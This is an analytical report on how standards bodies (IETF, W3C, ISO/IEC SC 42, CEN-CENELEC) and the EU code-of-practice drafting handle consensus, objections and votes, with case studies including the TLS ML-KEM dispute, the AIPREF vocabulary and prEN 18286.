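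RFC 7282 is also only advice, since the IETF published it as an "Informational" document. The older rules for working groups differ in emphasis. Under those rules the group's dominant view prevails, although a 51% majority isn't enough and the chair may not measure dominance by volume or persistence. *Review of draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013) criticised Resnick's draft for presenting "fundamental enhancements" to IETF practice as clarifications.

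The difference affects the second case most. A chair who follows Resnick can side with five people against a hundred, but it is hard to see how the view of those five could be the group's dominant one.

Neither text gives an objector a veto. In February 2026, a participant in the group responsible for TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, asked the chairs to treat a point as a "blocking objection". David Adrian replied, "Rough consensus is not veto-based" (exchange quoted in Kobeissi, 2026).

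### What restrains a chair

If objections aren't settled by the number of people on each side, a chair could in principle call any objection "addressed" and move on. The dispute in the TLS group is a good test of this danger. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein opposed a draft that would let TLS rely on ML-KEM, a newer encryption method designed to withstand quantum computers, without pairing it with an older one.

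In April 2025, the chairs asked whether the group should adopt the draft as its own work. After two weeks and about 40 messages, they declared rough consensus. Bernstein complained to the area directors and then to the IESG. In October, the IESG found no failure in how the area directors had handled his complaint (*Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft*, 2025). It declined to rule directly on whether the chairs had been right about the adoption. Both security area directors stayed out of the case.

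Bernstein appealed again two weeks later. This time the IESG asked for a new evaluation of the adoption call, which reached the same conclusion as the chairs. He then appealed to the IAB in April 2026 and lost. According to a notice quoted in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, a thread on a cryptography mailing list, the IAB did not find that the chairs had exceeded their discretion under RFC 2418.

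The IAB applied a lenient standard. It asked whether the chairs' ruling was within their powers, and a ruling can be within a chair's powers and still be mistaken. One argument for this leniency is that a board that reheard every dispute in full would soon become the real decision-maker, and people would stop trying to settle disputes in the working group. But an appeal is unlikely to succeed if its only complaint is that the chair weighed the arguments badly.

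Other restraints seem to have done more. The chairs can't publish anything on their own, because a draft has to pass the area director, an IETF-wide last call and the IESG. They also have to give their rulings in public, where critics can compare them with the archive. The TLS chairs found no consensus in their first last call on publishing the draft, in late 2025. They held two more before declaring rough consensus in July 2026, and the IESG then opened the IETF-wide last call. The opponents delayed the draft by at least seven months but didn't stop it in the working group.

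Part of the argument in the mailing-list thread was about whose objections count. One writer claimed that chairs could ignore dozens of people who joined in July to oppose the draft, because they hadn't participated before. Another replied that IETF policy doesn't rank people this way. The second writer has the better case. Resnick would let a chair discount a message that repeats an answered argument, whoever sends it. That doesn't justify discounting a new argument because its author arrived late, and the appeal rules explicitly protect people from outside the group.

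Bernstein had more success with a narrower objection to the new rulebook. Salz and Bradner's *2026bis update* (2026) reports that they removed some clarifying text after he pointed out that it wasn't in any of the documents they were merging. The editors could check that claim by comparing texts, whereas a claim that a chair misjudged a group's mood is very hard to prove. They also put off the more basic question of who determines consensus for the IETF as a whole. Their draft only implies that the IESG does.

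### Formal Objections at W3C

W3C is a membership organisation, and most of its members are companies, universities and public bodies. Before a working group can get its specification approved, it has to show that the draft has had "wide review", meaning that people outside the group had a fair chance to comment and that the group responded to them. Specialist groups check the draft's effects on accessibility, privacy, security and the use of different languages. W3C's members then review the finished text.

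Someone who still thinks a W3C decision is wrong can file a Formal Objection, which should give reasons and suggest a change that would resolve it. W3C staff first look for a compromise. If they fail, W3C convenes a council drawn from its Advisory Board, its Technical Architecture Group (a committee on the design of the web) and its chief executive. The council upholds or overrules the objection and publishes a report. Unlike an ordinary comment, a Formal Objection therefore obliges someone outside the working group to give a reasoned answer.

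In W3C (2026), an objector complained that a specification for digital credentials, such as a driving licence on a phone, relied on an ISO standard that isn't freely available. The council agreed that such references raise serious concerns, but allowed this one as an exception to its general preference because of the circumstances in which people would use the specification. Although the objection failed, the objector can cite the council's published statement of principle in later disputes.

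Before W3C introduced councils, its Director ruled on objections. The best-known case from that period concerned Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) 1.0, a standard for identifiers that people can create without a central registry. The objectors were Apple, Google and Mozilla, according to Biometric Update.

The main complaint was that the specification was incomplete. It describes the general form of an identifier but leaves the working details to separate "methods", each with its own specification. For example, one method might store identifiers on a blockchain and another on an ordinary website. PortSwigger's *DID promises to give web users more control over their digital identities* quotes Google's argument that the standard "is only useful with the use of 'DID methods'". Developers had already registered about 112 methods. Two systems could both follow the standard and still be unable to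 read each other's identifiers. Steele (2022) lists centralisation and sustainability as further concerns.

Supporters also complained about the timing of the objections. Biometric Update reports that the three companies had rarely taken part in the working group and had not raised these points there, which many in the field saw as an abuse of the process. The complaint has some merit, because a group can fix a problem far more easily in its first year than at the final review. But the timing doesn't affect whether the objections were correct, and a late reviewer may notice something that insiders no longer see.

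W3C staff wrote a report on the objections for the Director and let the objectors correct it. The staff had defended the number of methods by comparing it with today's 346 URL schemes (prefixes such as "http" and "mailto"). In *Fwd: Report for the DiD Formal Objections*, an objector answers that the fair comparison is with the 15 or so schemes that existed or that people had imagined when URLs first became a standard. A staff member accepted this and promised to change the report. Other organisers should also let objectors check how a report describes their case, since it takes little effort.

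The Director overruled all three objections on 30 June 2022, after considering input from the objectors, the working group and the Technical Architecture Group. The decision favored the developers who were already building on the standard, and left questions about individual methods for later reviews of those methods. W3C's *Disposition of comments and Director's decision on DiD 1.0* explains that the rules required the Director to publish the substance of the dissent and respond to it at least 14 days before the standard came out. W3C announced the standard 19 days after the decision. Outsiders could see less during the dispute. In January 2022, according to Steele, only W3C members could read the summaries of the objections.

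The Director made a partial concession to the objectors by recommending that the working group use its next term to produce standard methods and show that different implementations work together. This led to a second dispute in 2023, when a participant who had worked on DIDs for years complained in *response to 'Call for Review'* that the chairs were using a non-binding recommendation to push through a new charter without seeking consensus. Le Hégaret of the W3C staff circulated a Formal Objection to that charter as background for a council.

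W3C's *Decentralized Identifier Working Group Charter* (2024), which took effect that April, gives the group the more modest mission of maintaining the standard and seeking agreement on how software should look up an identifier. Overruling the objections in 2022 settled whether W3C would publish the standard, but the argument about how the methods should work together continued for nearly two more years.

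### AI preferences and a failed last call

The IETF's AI Preferences group (AIPREF) is writing a standard way for publishers to state whether AI systems may use their content. The standard does not address the safety of frontier models, but it is a useful case here because AI companies, publishers and researchers all have strong interests in the result and most of the argument is public.

A news site that wants to appear in search results but doesn't want AI companies to train on its articles could publish the line "train-ai=n, search=y" in robots.txt, a file that many sites already use to instruct web crawlers. If a crawler finds two conflicting statements, the more restrictive one applies. The standard doesn't make anyone obey, but some laws and contracts might. Internet Society's *AI Preferences (aipref)* (2026) links the work to the copyright chapter of the EU code of practice.

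The IETF set up the group on 7 January 2025 and gave it until the end of August to send the IESG two documents, one defining the vocabulary and the other explaining how to attach a preference to a file or website, according to IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*. In July, a design team made up of some of the group's participants met for two days. Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025), an update from co-editor Paul Keller's organisation, reports that the chairs saw reasonable agreement, with two points outstanding. These were whether to have an umbrella category for all automated use, and how to treat inference, meaning a finished model's use of content when it answers a question.

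The chairs held a working-group last call on the vocabulary, but it failed. The call ended on 18 September 2025, and five days later the IETF moved both deadlines back by a year, to August 2026.

In *AI Preferences* (2025), IETF slides for a meeting in Zürich that October, the chairs admitted that they had misread the group. Many people had joined since the earlier meetings, and the strength of the disagreement had not been apparent before. The chairs thought the group could agree on a preference about AI training, but found little consensus on inference or on the umbrella category. They also asked whether the group could still achieve its charter.

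This is evidence of the power chairs have. These chairs could have treated the newcomers as late arrivals and declared rough consensus among the original participants. Instead, they chose to report failure, although it meant missing their own deadline. An optimistic chair might have declared consensus, but would probably have faced the same objections again at the IETF-wide last call.

The chairs listed the disputed terms in their slides but did not name the objectors. Publishers were clearly one important group. The BBC's Chris Needham answered the last call on its final day. According to EDRLab, which works on digital publishing, publishers need search engines to send them readers, and most would allow ordinary search. The "deal breakers" are search engines that rewrite headlines and excerpts, or answer the question so fully that nobody visits the site. Publishers also feared that sites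 refusing AI training might lose their place in search results.

Search companies now use AI in ordinary search, so a broad refusal of AI use could remove a site from results in which its owner wants to appear. Other participants worried about accessibility, research and archives. For example, a library might need to process a page automatically for a blind reader even though the publisher had refused automated use.

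The group tried several ways around the deadlock. Open Future's *IETF AI Preferences vocabulary* (2025) describes one considered in Zürich, which based categories on what a system produces instead of what goes into it. A publisher could then object to AI answers without needing to know how a company had built its search engine. The proposal looked promising for a few weeks but did not hold up under closer criticism. IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), an AI-generated account of the November meeting that may contain errors, describes the group as "back to square one".

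By March 2026, the chairs had decided to aim for a minimal version, and the editors had removed many of the contested terms, including the one for AI output, according to minutes in IETF's *AI Preferences Working Group Materials* (2026). In April, the group agreed to drop its definitions of "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" because it didn't need them to define the remaining terms (IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes*, 2026). This also avoided an argument about what AI is, which could have lasted years.

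Even the two categories that remained kept changing. The table compares Keller and Thomson's December 2025 version of the vocabulary with *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026).

| Question | December 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What does "train-ai" cover? | Training or fine-tuning a foundation model | Changing the learned parameters of any model that generates synthetic content |
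| What may "search" display? | A link and word-for-word excerpts | A link and excerpts that help users judge relevance, with minor changes such as translation, but no summaries |
| When may someone ignore a preference? | Gives examples, including accessibility, research and preservation | Leaves the choice to the recipient and gives no examples |

The new wording on search gives publishers an explicit exclusion of AI summaries and lets search companies use AI internally and make small changes to what they display. The last row shows a different method, which is to remove a disputed passage and leave the question to law and contracts. That makes agreement easier but makes the standard less informative for a publisher who wants to know what its preference will achieve.

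The group missed its second deadline too. Keller and Thomson warned in the August 2026 version that its contents "DO NOT REFLECT CONSENSUS" in whole or in part. They posted another version on 14 September, and the group met online on 21 October. In the autumn, participants were still arguing on the group's public IETF list about basic matters, such as when content counts as "directly provided by the user". One participant posted a new proposal for a training signal on 30 October.

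By 6 November 2026, more than 14 months after the original deadline, the chairs had not announced a new last call. They were preparing for an IETF meeting in San Francisco and polling the group about another meeting in February 2027.

While the standard is delayed, publishers have no widely recognised way to refuse AI training, and companies that collect content can carry on much as before. A participant who prefers this situation gains from every unresolved objection, sincere or not. In Zürich, the chairs asked whether the group could deliver the training preference on its own and leave the rest for later. That would have given publishers something to use while the argument about search continued, but a year later the group was still trying to finish both together.

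## Comments and votes in ISO, IEC and the European standards bodies

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) vote on whether to publish a standard, so they are less likely than the IETF to debate for a year without a result. The voters are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN or the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). A company or charity that wants to affect the outcome usually has to persuade one of these bodies.

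ISO and IEC write AI standards through a joint committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, in which each country has one vote. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, have their own AI committee, JTC 21, which writes standards that companies can use to show they comply with the EU AI Act.

### From committee draft to final draft

SC 42 has worked under new rules since 5 October 2026. ISO (2026) announced them in a letter to members that May, as a single replacement for the separate procedures of ISO, IEC and their joint committee on information technology. ISO/IEC (2026) publish them as Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives.

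A national body can join SC 42 as a participating member, which must vote on the committee's ballots and contribute to its meetings, or as an observing member, which may comment and attend meetings but has no vote inside the committee. Every national body may vote on enquiry drafts and final drafts, even if it has never joined SC 42.

| Stage | Time allowed | Who takes part | What the draft needs to move on |
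|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal for new work | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it | Participating members vote | Two thirds of votes in favour, and experts from at least five participating members |
| Committee draft | 8 weeks, or up to 16 if the chair extends it | Participating and observing members comment | Consensus, in the chair's judgement |
| Enquiry draft | 12 weeks | All national bodies vote and comment | Two thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
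| Final draft | 6 weeks | All national bodies vote | The same as for an enquiry draft |

A working group of experts writes the text. Participating members appoint most of the experts, who act in a personal capacity and don't have to follow their country's position. When the group agrees on a working draft, the committee circulates it as a committee draft.

The committee stage is the best time to ask for a substantial change, because nobody has voted on the draft yet. Within four weeks of the closing date, the committee's secretariat circulates all the comments and proposes discussing the draft at a meeting, issuing a revised committee draft or going straight to the enquiry. If two participating members object within eight weeks to a proposal to proceed without a meeting, the committee has to hold one.

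The chair decides when the committee has reached consensus. As in the IETF's rough consensus, opponents have a right to be heard but no veto. If an important part of the affected interests maintains its opposition on a substantial issue, the chair must try in good faith to resolve it, but may go ahead if the attempt fails. A chair who is unsure can rely on a two-thirds vote instead. The chair can also skip the committee stage, in which case most national bodies first comment formally at the enquiry.

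From the enquiry onwards, the committee counts votes. A national body votes yes, votes no or abstains, and must give technical reasons for a no. It cannot make a yes vote conditional on a change to the draft. A national body that likes most of a draft but finds one serious error must therefore either vote no or vote yes and trust the working group to fix it.

The ballot clauses leave the layout of comments to separate instructions. ISO's long-standing template is a table with one row per comment. The commenter gives the country, line number and clause, and marks the comment as general, technical or editorial. The commenter then explains the problem and proposes new wording, and the secretariat writes its response in the last column. Stanford's comments on AI 800-1 would have fitted this table with little rewriting.

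ISO and IEC committees must respond to every comment, which is more than NIST has to do for its voluntary guidance. Within 12 weeks of the end of an enquiry, the secretariat must send national bodies a report with the result, all the comments and its observations on each. But the public doesn't automatically receive the report, and ISO requires a user account for SC 42's working documents. An outsider who wants to know what happened to a comment will probably have to ask the national body that submitted it.

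If the draft passes the enquiry and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. If the working group makes technical changes, the committee must put the new text to another vote, either as a final draft or as a revised enquiry draft with an eight-week ballot. The committee can't make technical changes to a final draft. The secretariat records any comments on it as "noted for future consideration", so a country that finds a serious fault this late can only vote no.

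The committee draft and the two ballots take at least 26 weeks, not counting the time to write and revise the text. Under the new rules, ISO automatically cancels a project that does not reach approval within 36 months, although an international standard can get one extension of up to a year. If AIPREF had missed its deadlines under such a rule, it would at least have known the date by which it had to reach agreement or stop work.

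### Counting the votes

A draft must pass two tests at the enquiry and again as a final draft:

- Two-thirds test: at least two thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour.
- Quarter test: no more than a quarter of the votes from all national bodies are negative.

Abstentions don't count in either test, and neither do negative votes that come without any technical comments.

In this worked example with invented figures, 17 of 24 participating members vote yes and 7 vote no. Four other national bodies vote, three in favour and one against. The middle column shows the result if all the votes count, and the right-hand column shows the result if two of the participating members gave no technical reasons for voting no.

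| | All votes count | Two negative votes drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Participating members in favour | 17 of 24 (70.8%) | 17 of 22 (77.3%) |
| Two-thirds test | Passes | Passes |
| Negative votes from all bodies | 8 of 28 (28.6%) | 6 of 26 (23.1%) |
| Quarter test | Fails | Passes |
| Result | Not approved | Approved |

Two countries could defeat this draft by each voting against it with a paragraph of technical argument, but sending only a general complaint would help it pass, because votes against a draft are excluded if they lack technical reasons. If the committee's staff doubt that a vote's reasons are technical, they can't discard it on their own and must contact the national body within two weeks. If the two sides can't agree, the dispute goes to the technical management board, which oversees all the committees.

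The quarter test is usually the harder one to pass. If only participating members vote, a draft needs 75% support, which also satisfies the two-thirds test. The two-thirds test matters when countries outside the committee support a draft more strongly than the countries that worked on it. Suppose the 24 participating members split 15 to 9 and 12 other bodies all vote yes. The draft passes the quarter test, because 9 of the 36 votes are negative and exactly a quarter is allowed, but it fails the two-thirds test because 62.5% of the participating members support it.

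A committee whose draft fails can revise it and hold another vote, return to the committee stage, cancel the project, or turn the text into a Technical Specification. A Technical Specification can contain requirements, as a full standard does, but it needs only two thirds of the participating members' votes. The draft in the worked example had 70.8%, so it could have become a Technical Specification with the same votes. Opponents who defeat a draft at the enquiry may therefore still see it published in that form.

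### Who sits on SC 42

ISO listed 31 participating and 16 observing members for SC 42 in December 2020. By September 2025, those numbers had risen to 49 and 26, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). If all 49 participating members voted and no other body did, 13 negative votes would be enough to block a draft.

More than 800 experts work on the committee's projects, and about 250 people attend its main meetings, half of them remotely. A third of the member countries are developing nations. ANSI runs the secretariat, and the chair, Wael Diab, is also American. Two of the five main working group leaders come from Ireland, and the others come from the United States, Japan and China. The rules require the chair and the working group leaders to set aside their national positions.

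The business plan gives the number of countries and experts but not the experts' employers, so it can't show how much influence AI companies have. Although each country has one vote, a multinational company can place staff on the national committees of several countries, which a charity with three employees can't do.

Consumer groups, unions and other outside organisations can join SC 42 as liaisons. ISO lists 25 organisations with category A status, including Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and Small Business Standards. They can propose new standards, appoint experts to working groups and comment on drafts. Three more, including the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, have category C status, which lets them take part only in working groups.

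None of these organisations can vote, but they have some influence because a good expert in a working group can change the text before any country votes. The expert may have to attend meetings for two or three years, and few unions can spare one for that long.

In 2024 SC 42 identified involving consumer and societal interests as a challenge. Its business plan lists the challenge as resolved, citing a project the OECD proposed, a work plan with the World Economic Forum, and a rise in the number of member countries. These additions are useful, but they don't bring in consumers or workers.

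A group that wants to influence a vote should also join its national body's AI committee, or at least write to it. The Directives make national bodies responsible for taking account of all relevant interests in their country, and encourage them to abstain if those interests can't agree. The group should write early in the 12 weeks, because the national committee needs time to agree on a position before it votes.

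### The European route and prEN 18286

CEN and CENELEC also consult the public through their national members. During an enquiry, each national body circulates the draft in its own country, collects comments and casts a vote. The votes are weighted by population. Under recent editions of the two bodies' internal regulations, at least 55% of the countries that vote must be in favour, and those countries must have at least 65% of the voting countries' total population. A negative vote from Germany is therefore much harder to overcome than one from Malta, whereas in SC 42 the two would count equally.

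The first draft to go through this process for the AI Act was prEN 18286 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). It covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to make sure that its AI systems meet the law. Adam Leon Smith, who helps lead SC 42's work on testing, calls it a "home-grown" European standard in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The draft also overtook one that JTC 21 was developing with ISO and IEC.

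Outsiders could easily have been confused about when to comment. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* gives 30 October 2025 as the start of the enquiry, and the law firm CMS said it would close on 27 December. But DIN (2026) published the German edition on 20 February and took comments until 20 April. A German company relying on the December date would have thought the enquiry was over before its national body had published the draft.

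Access to the text also varied. DIN charged at least €149.80 for a copy of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), while the Greek national body displayed it online. Before paying, a small organisation can ask its national body whether it can read the draft for free.

CEN and CENELEC approved the standard in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. The enquiry result was evidently positive, but the two bodies don't seem to have published the number of votes on each side. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records a "closure of vote" on 11 June, which could refer to a second vote by the national members or to a formal step after the enquiry.

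Digital Policy Alert reports that the standard took effect for the AI Act on 14 October 2026, after the European Commission listed it in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators will presume that a company that follows a listed standard meets the legal duties the standard covers. A loophole in the standard could therefore let a company comply formally without doing what the law intends.

### Skipping the final vote

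European standards normally go to a "formal vote" after the enquiry. In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC decided that some of JTC 21's drafts could do without it. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) sets out the two main changes:

- A small group of experts who were already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see the drafts for information and final comments before the public enquiry.
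- If the result of an enquiry was positive, CEN and CENELEC would publish the standard without a formal vote. JTC 21 would deal with the comments in the next version and start work on it immediately after publication.

The boards wanted the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026 and described the measures as exceptional and temporary.

They had good reasons to hurry. Companies originally had to meet the Act's rules for many high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, by 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* argues that the lack of standards and final guidance made this date unrealistic for many businesses. Without a standard, a company has to work out for itself what a broad legal duty means in practice. This is much easier for a large company with its own lawyers.

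The formal vote also adds more time than the ballot itself takes. Under the ISO and IEC rules, the steps after an enquiry can take up to 34 weeks: 16 to prepare the final text, 12 to distribute it and 6 to vote. If the European steps take about as long, skipping them could save more than half a year. National members would lose only a yes-or-no vote on a text they had already approved.

The best argument against the decision is that the European boards postponed dealing with the comments before anyone had written them. ISO and IEC also let a draft skip its final ballot, but only after the working group has considered the comments and decided whether the text needs technical changes. If a commenter finds a serious error in the European text, companies may have to use the faulty version until the next one appears, and the boards gave no date for that.

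Skipping the formal vote also reduces the national members' influence. A member might vote yes at the enquiry because it expects the working group to correct a problem, and normally it could vote no later if the correction never came. Without a formal vote, a careful member should vote no at the enquiry if the draft contains any error it can't accept, and this could make it harder for drafts to pass the enquiry.

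The small drafting group is easier to defend, because large committees are bad at writing clear text and other experts still see the result before the enquiry. But CEN and CENELEC did not name the group's members or the six drafts when they announced the decision, so outsiders couldn't check whether the group was balanced.

The case for speed became much weaker in July 2026, when the EU postponed the deadlines. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that the EU did this partly to allow time for the standards. The rules for high-risk uses such as employment and education now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI safety components in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

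JTC 21's draft *AI Risk Management* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026) went to enquiry in May 2026, about 19 months before the new deadline of December 2027. A 12-week enquiry followed by the full 34 weeks would have ended in spring 2027 and left companies roughly eight months to adapt, which is tight but probably worth it for a standard on risk. CEN and CENELEC should have reconsidered the exception once they knew about the delay.

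If they keep the exception, they could remove most of the harm by sorting the comments before publishing the standard. The working group would correct any error that made the standard unsafe or inconsistent with the law, and leave the other comments for the next version. It would also publish its answer to each comment and a date for that version.

Consumer bodies, unions and small-business groups have a recognised place in JTC 21 because EU law requires the European standards bodies to encourage them to take part. The consumer organisation ANEC says its experts contributed to prEN 18286 from the beginning. CEN and CENELEC say they consulted such groups about the October decision and that JTC 21 has a task group on inclusiveness. But only national members vote, so these groups depend on JTC 21 to take their comments seriously, and they lose more than most when it postpones dealing with comments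 until after publication.

The secrecy of the process has since drawn official criticism. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, raised the matter with the Commission in November 2026.

### Standards for frontier models

Neither committee appears to be writing a standard specifically for frontier models. SC 42's business plan includes several related projects, such as a series on testing AI systems and projects on generative AI risks and incident reporting. One of its working groups plans to look at data management for AI agents within a year. The plan mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI) only as a "potential AGI related topic" for five or more years ahead, which is slow for a field in which companies release new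 models every few months.

JTC 21 is working mainly on standards for the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. The EU is relying on a separate code of practice for general-purpose models, including the most capable ones.

SC 42 could move faster by using a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO and IEC allow for urgent market needs. The specification requires an eight-week ballot and a simple majority of the participating members that vote. SC 42 could also adopt a document that another organisation had already published, and its chair could start that ballot without a committee vote. But a specification could pass by 25 votes to 24, so companies and governments would have less reason to treat it as an international consensus.

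## Drafting the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU could not wait for JTC 21 to write standards for frontier models, because the AI Act's duties for their developers applied from 2 August 2025. Instead, it had independent experts draft a code of practice with about 1,000 participants. The Commission published all three drafts and the final text online, so anyone can see what changed, but the reasons for the changes are much harder to find.

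### What the code does and who wrote it

The AI Act gives every developer of a general-purpose model duties on transparency and copyright. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must also assess and reduce those risks. The Act states these duties broadly, and the code turns them into specific measures. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the code as a bridge until harmonised European standards exist.

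Signing the code is voluntary. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, while other companies have to show it some other way. *AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm UGGC Avocats, calls this a presumption of compliance. That overstates the code's legal effect, because the Act reserves that presumption for harmonised standards. The firm also reports that the Commission plans to check non-signers more strictly.

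The Act requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to encourage and facilitate such codes. In 2024 the AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered risk assessment, technical measures against risk, and governance. According to the Commission's call for participants, the chairs were to synthesise all the submissions. The AI Office ran the meetings and documented the results.

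Once the chairs had finished, the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, would judge whether the text was adequate. If it wasn't, the Commission would write common rules itself. The chairs therefore needed a text that governments would accept and the main companies would sign. They did not need similar approval from authors or civil society groups, which probably explains much of the dispute that followed.

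### Sixty days for three drafts

| Step | Dates | Days for written comment | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation before drafting | 30 July to 18 September 2024 | 50 | Anyone; about 430 submissions |
| Opening meeting | 30 September 2024 | None | Nearly 1,000 attendees |
| First draft | 14 to 28 November 2024 | 14 | Registered participants; 354 submissions |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 to 15 January 2025 | 27 | Registered participants |
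| Third draft | 11 to 30 March 2025 | 19 | Registered participants |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | None | No comment round |

The process took 345 days from the start of the consultation to the final text. Participants could send written comments on a draft for 60 of those days (17%). Including the opening consultation brings the total to 110 days (32%). NIST allowed 60 days for comments on a single guide to benchmark tests.

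The opening consultation allowed the most time for comment. The AI Office first set a deadline of 10 September and said in its background paper (European Commission, 2024) that the answers would form the basis of the first draft. Ten trade associations complained that six weeks during the summer recess was too short and asked for at least two more, according to Euronews (2024). The AI Office extended the deadline by eight days, to 18 September (Digital Policy Alert, *Closed consultation on General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2024).

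People who wanted to work on the drafts had to register by 25 August 2024, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Anyone who heard about the code that autumn could read the drafts but had no formal way to comment on them. In this respect, the code was less open than a NIST comment round or an IETF mailing list.

The AI Office had promised participants that they could comment at each meeting or in writing within two weeks. They had 14 days to comment on the first draft, as promised, but they also had a week of meetings in that time. They had 27 days for the second draft, over Christmas and New Year. Written comments closed on 15 January, but the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) lists a governance meeting on 16 January and a copyright meeting on 17 January.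 Members of those two groups could still speak at the meetings, but they had to submit written comments before hearing the chairs discuss the draft.

The chairs had too little time as well. They received the 354 submissions on the first draft by 28 November and issued the second draft 15 working days later. If each submission made eight points, four people each handling 40 a day would have needed about 18 working days just to sort them. In their opening statement to the second draft, the chairs admitted that the short interval had limited them mainly to clarifying the text, adding detail and refining how the measures should vary with a company's size and risk.

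The chairs took longer over the third draft, which arrived about three weeks late. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the finished code, which the chairs missed by more than two months. The final text came out 23 days before the duties applied.

The last comment period closed 102 days before the code came out, so the chairs spent almost a third of the process revising a text that most participants could no longer comment on. The delay gave the AI Office a chance to hold one more round of comments. Two weeks in June on the nearly finished text would have let participants check the last changes, and the code could still have come out in July.

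### Access for companies and for everyone else

Model developers attended the same meetings as other participants and also had their own workshops with the chairs in each drafting round. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) explains that the code was addressed mainly to developers, who could discuss its content directly with the chairs. The workshops followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not who said it. The AI Office promised to give every participant high-level minutes.

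The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl investigated the process using interviews with insiders and leaked lobbying papers. Corporate Europe Observatory published the findings in April 2025 as *Coded for Privileged Access*. Nearly half the companies reportedly invited to the workshops were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. Sources told the campaigners that participants never received the promised minutes.

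The other 350 or so organisations had much less direct contact with the chairs. Participants submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. They could not unmute themselves or use a chat. One representative of authors asked for a list of participants, did not get one, and wrote down the names she saw on the screen so that she could look for allies. Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop of their own and got one only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19 said the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

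Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). This is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's own *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which states that developers were invited to dedicated workshops in addition to the general meetings.

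The Commission could have defended itself better by pointing out that developers have to carry out the code's measures and know which tests are practical, and that the Act didn't require the AI Office to include civil society at all. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the campaigners that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise for this reason. Separate workshops can be justified if the other participants learn what the companies asked for and can respond, which they couldn't do if the minutes never arrived.

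Not everyone felt shut out. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, began its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025) by welcoming the openness it had encountered. The campaigners' account also relies partly on anonymous sources who were unhappy with the result, but the complaint does not depend on them because the Commission's notices confirm the main difference in access.

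Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* makes a more serious allegation, that leading US companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text during the closed months after March. If so, a few companies in effect had the extra round that the others were denied. The claim comes from critics of those companies, and there doesn't seem to be a public list of meetings to check it against.

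The campaigners also objected to the AI Office's outside contractors, which were the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and a think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells generative AI services, and the think tank's paying members included large technology companies. According to the campaigners' sources, the contractors reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. That would be a sensitive task, because drafters who read only a summary would not see what the contractors had left out.

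Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest, though they could compromise the contractors. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the two groups were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman. An organiser can avoid most of this suspicion by publishing the contractors' declarations of interest and showing commenters how the summaries describe their submissions.

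### Following two provisions through the drafts

The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. It had 16 commitments in the third draft and has 10 in the final version.

The first draft listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, and the second draft narrowed this to large-scale illegal discrimination. Companies would have had to assess and reduce every systemic risk on the list. The second draft also introduced a weaker category of additional risks for companies to consider. Google and Microsoft then argued, in papers sent to member states, that illegal discrimination belonged in the weaker category. The chairs moved it there in the third draft.

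Corporate Europe Observatory found that the two companies had used identical wording, and concluded that they had coordinated. The matching wording does suggest coordination, or at least a common source such as a trade association, but it doesn't show that the chairs moved the risk because the companies asked. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of these models, and much weaker software can also discriminate on a large scale. The chairs may have found that legal argument convincing regardless of who made it. Without a published answer to the comments, outsiders can't tell whether the law or the lobbying mattered more.

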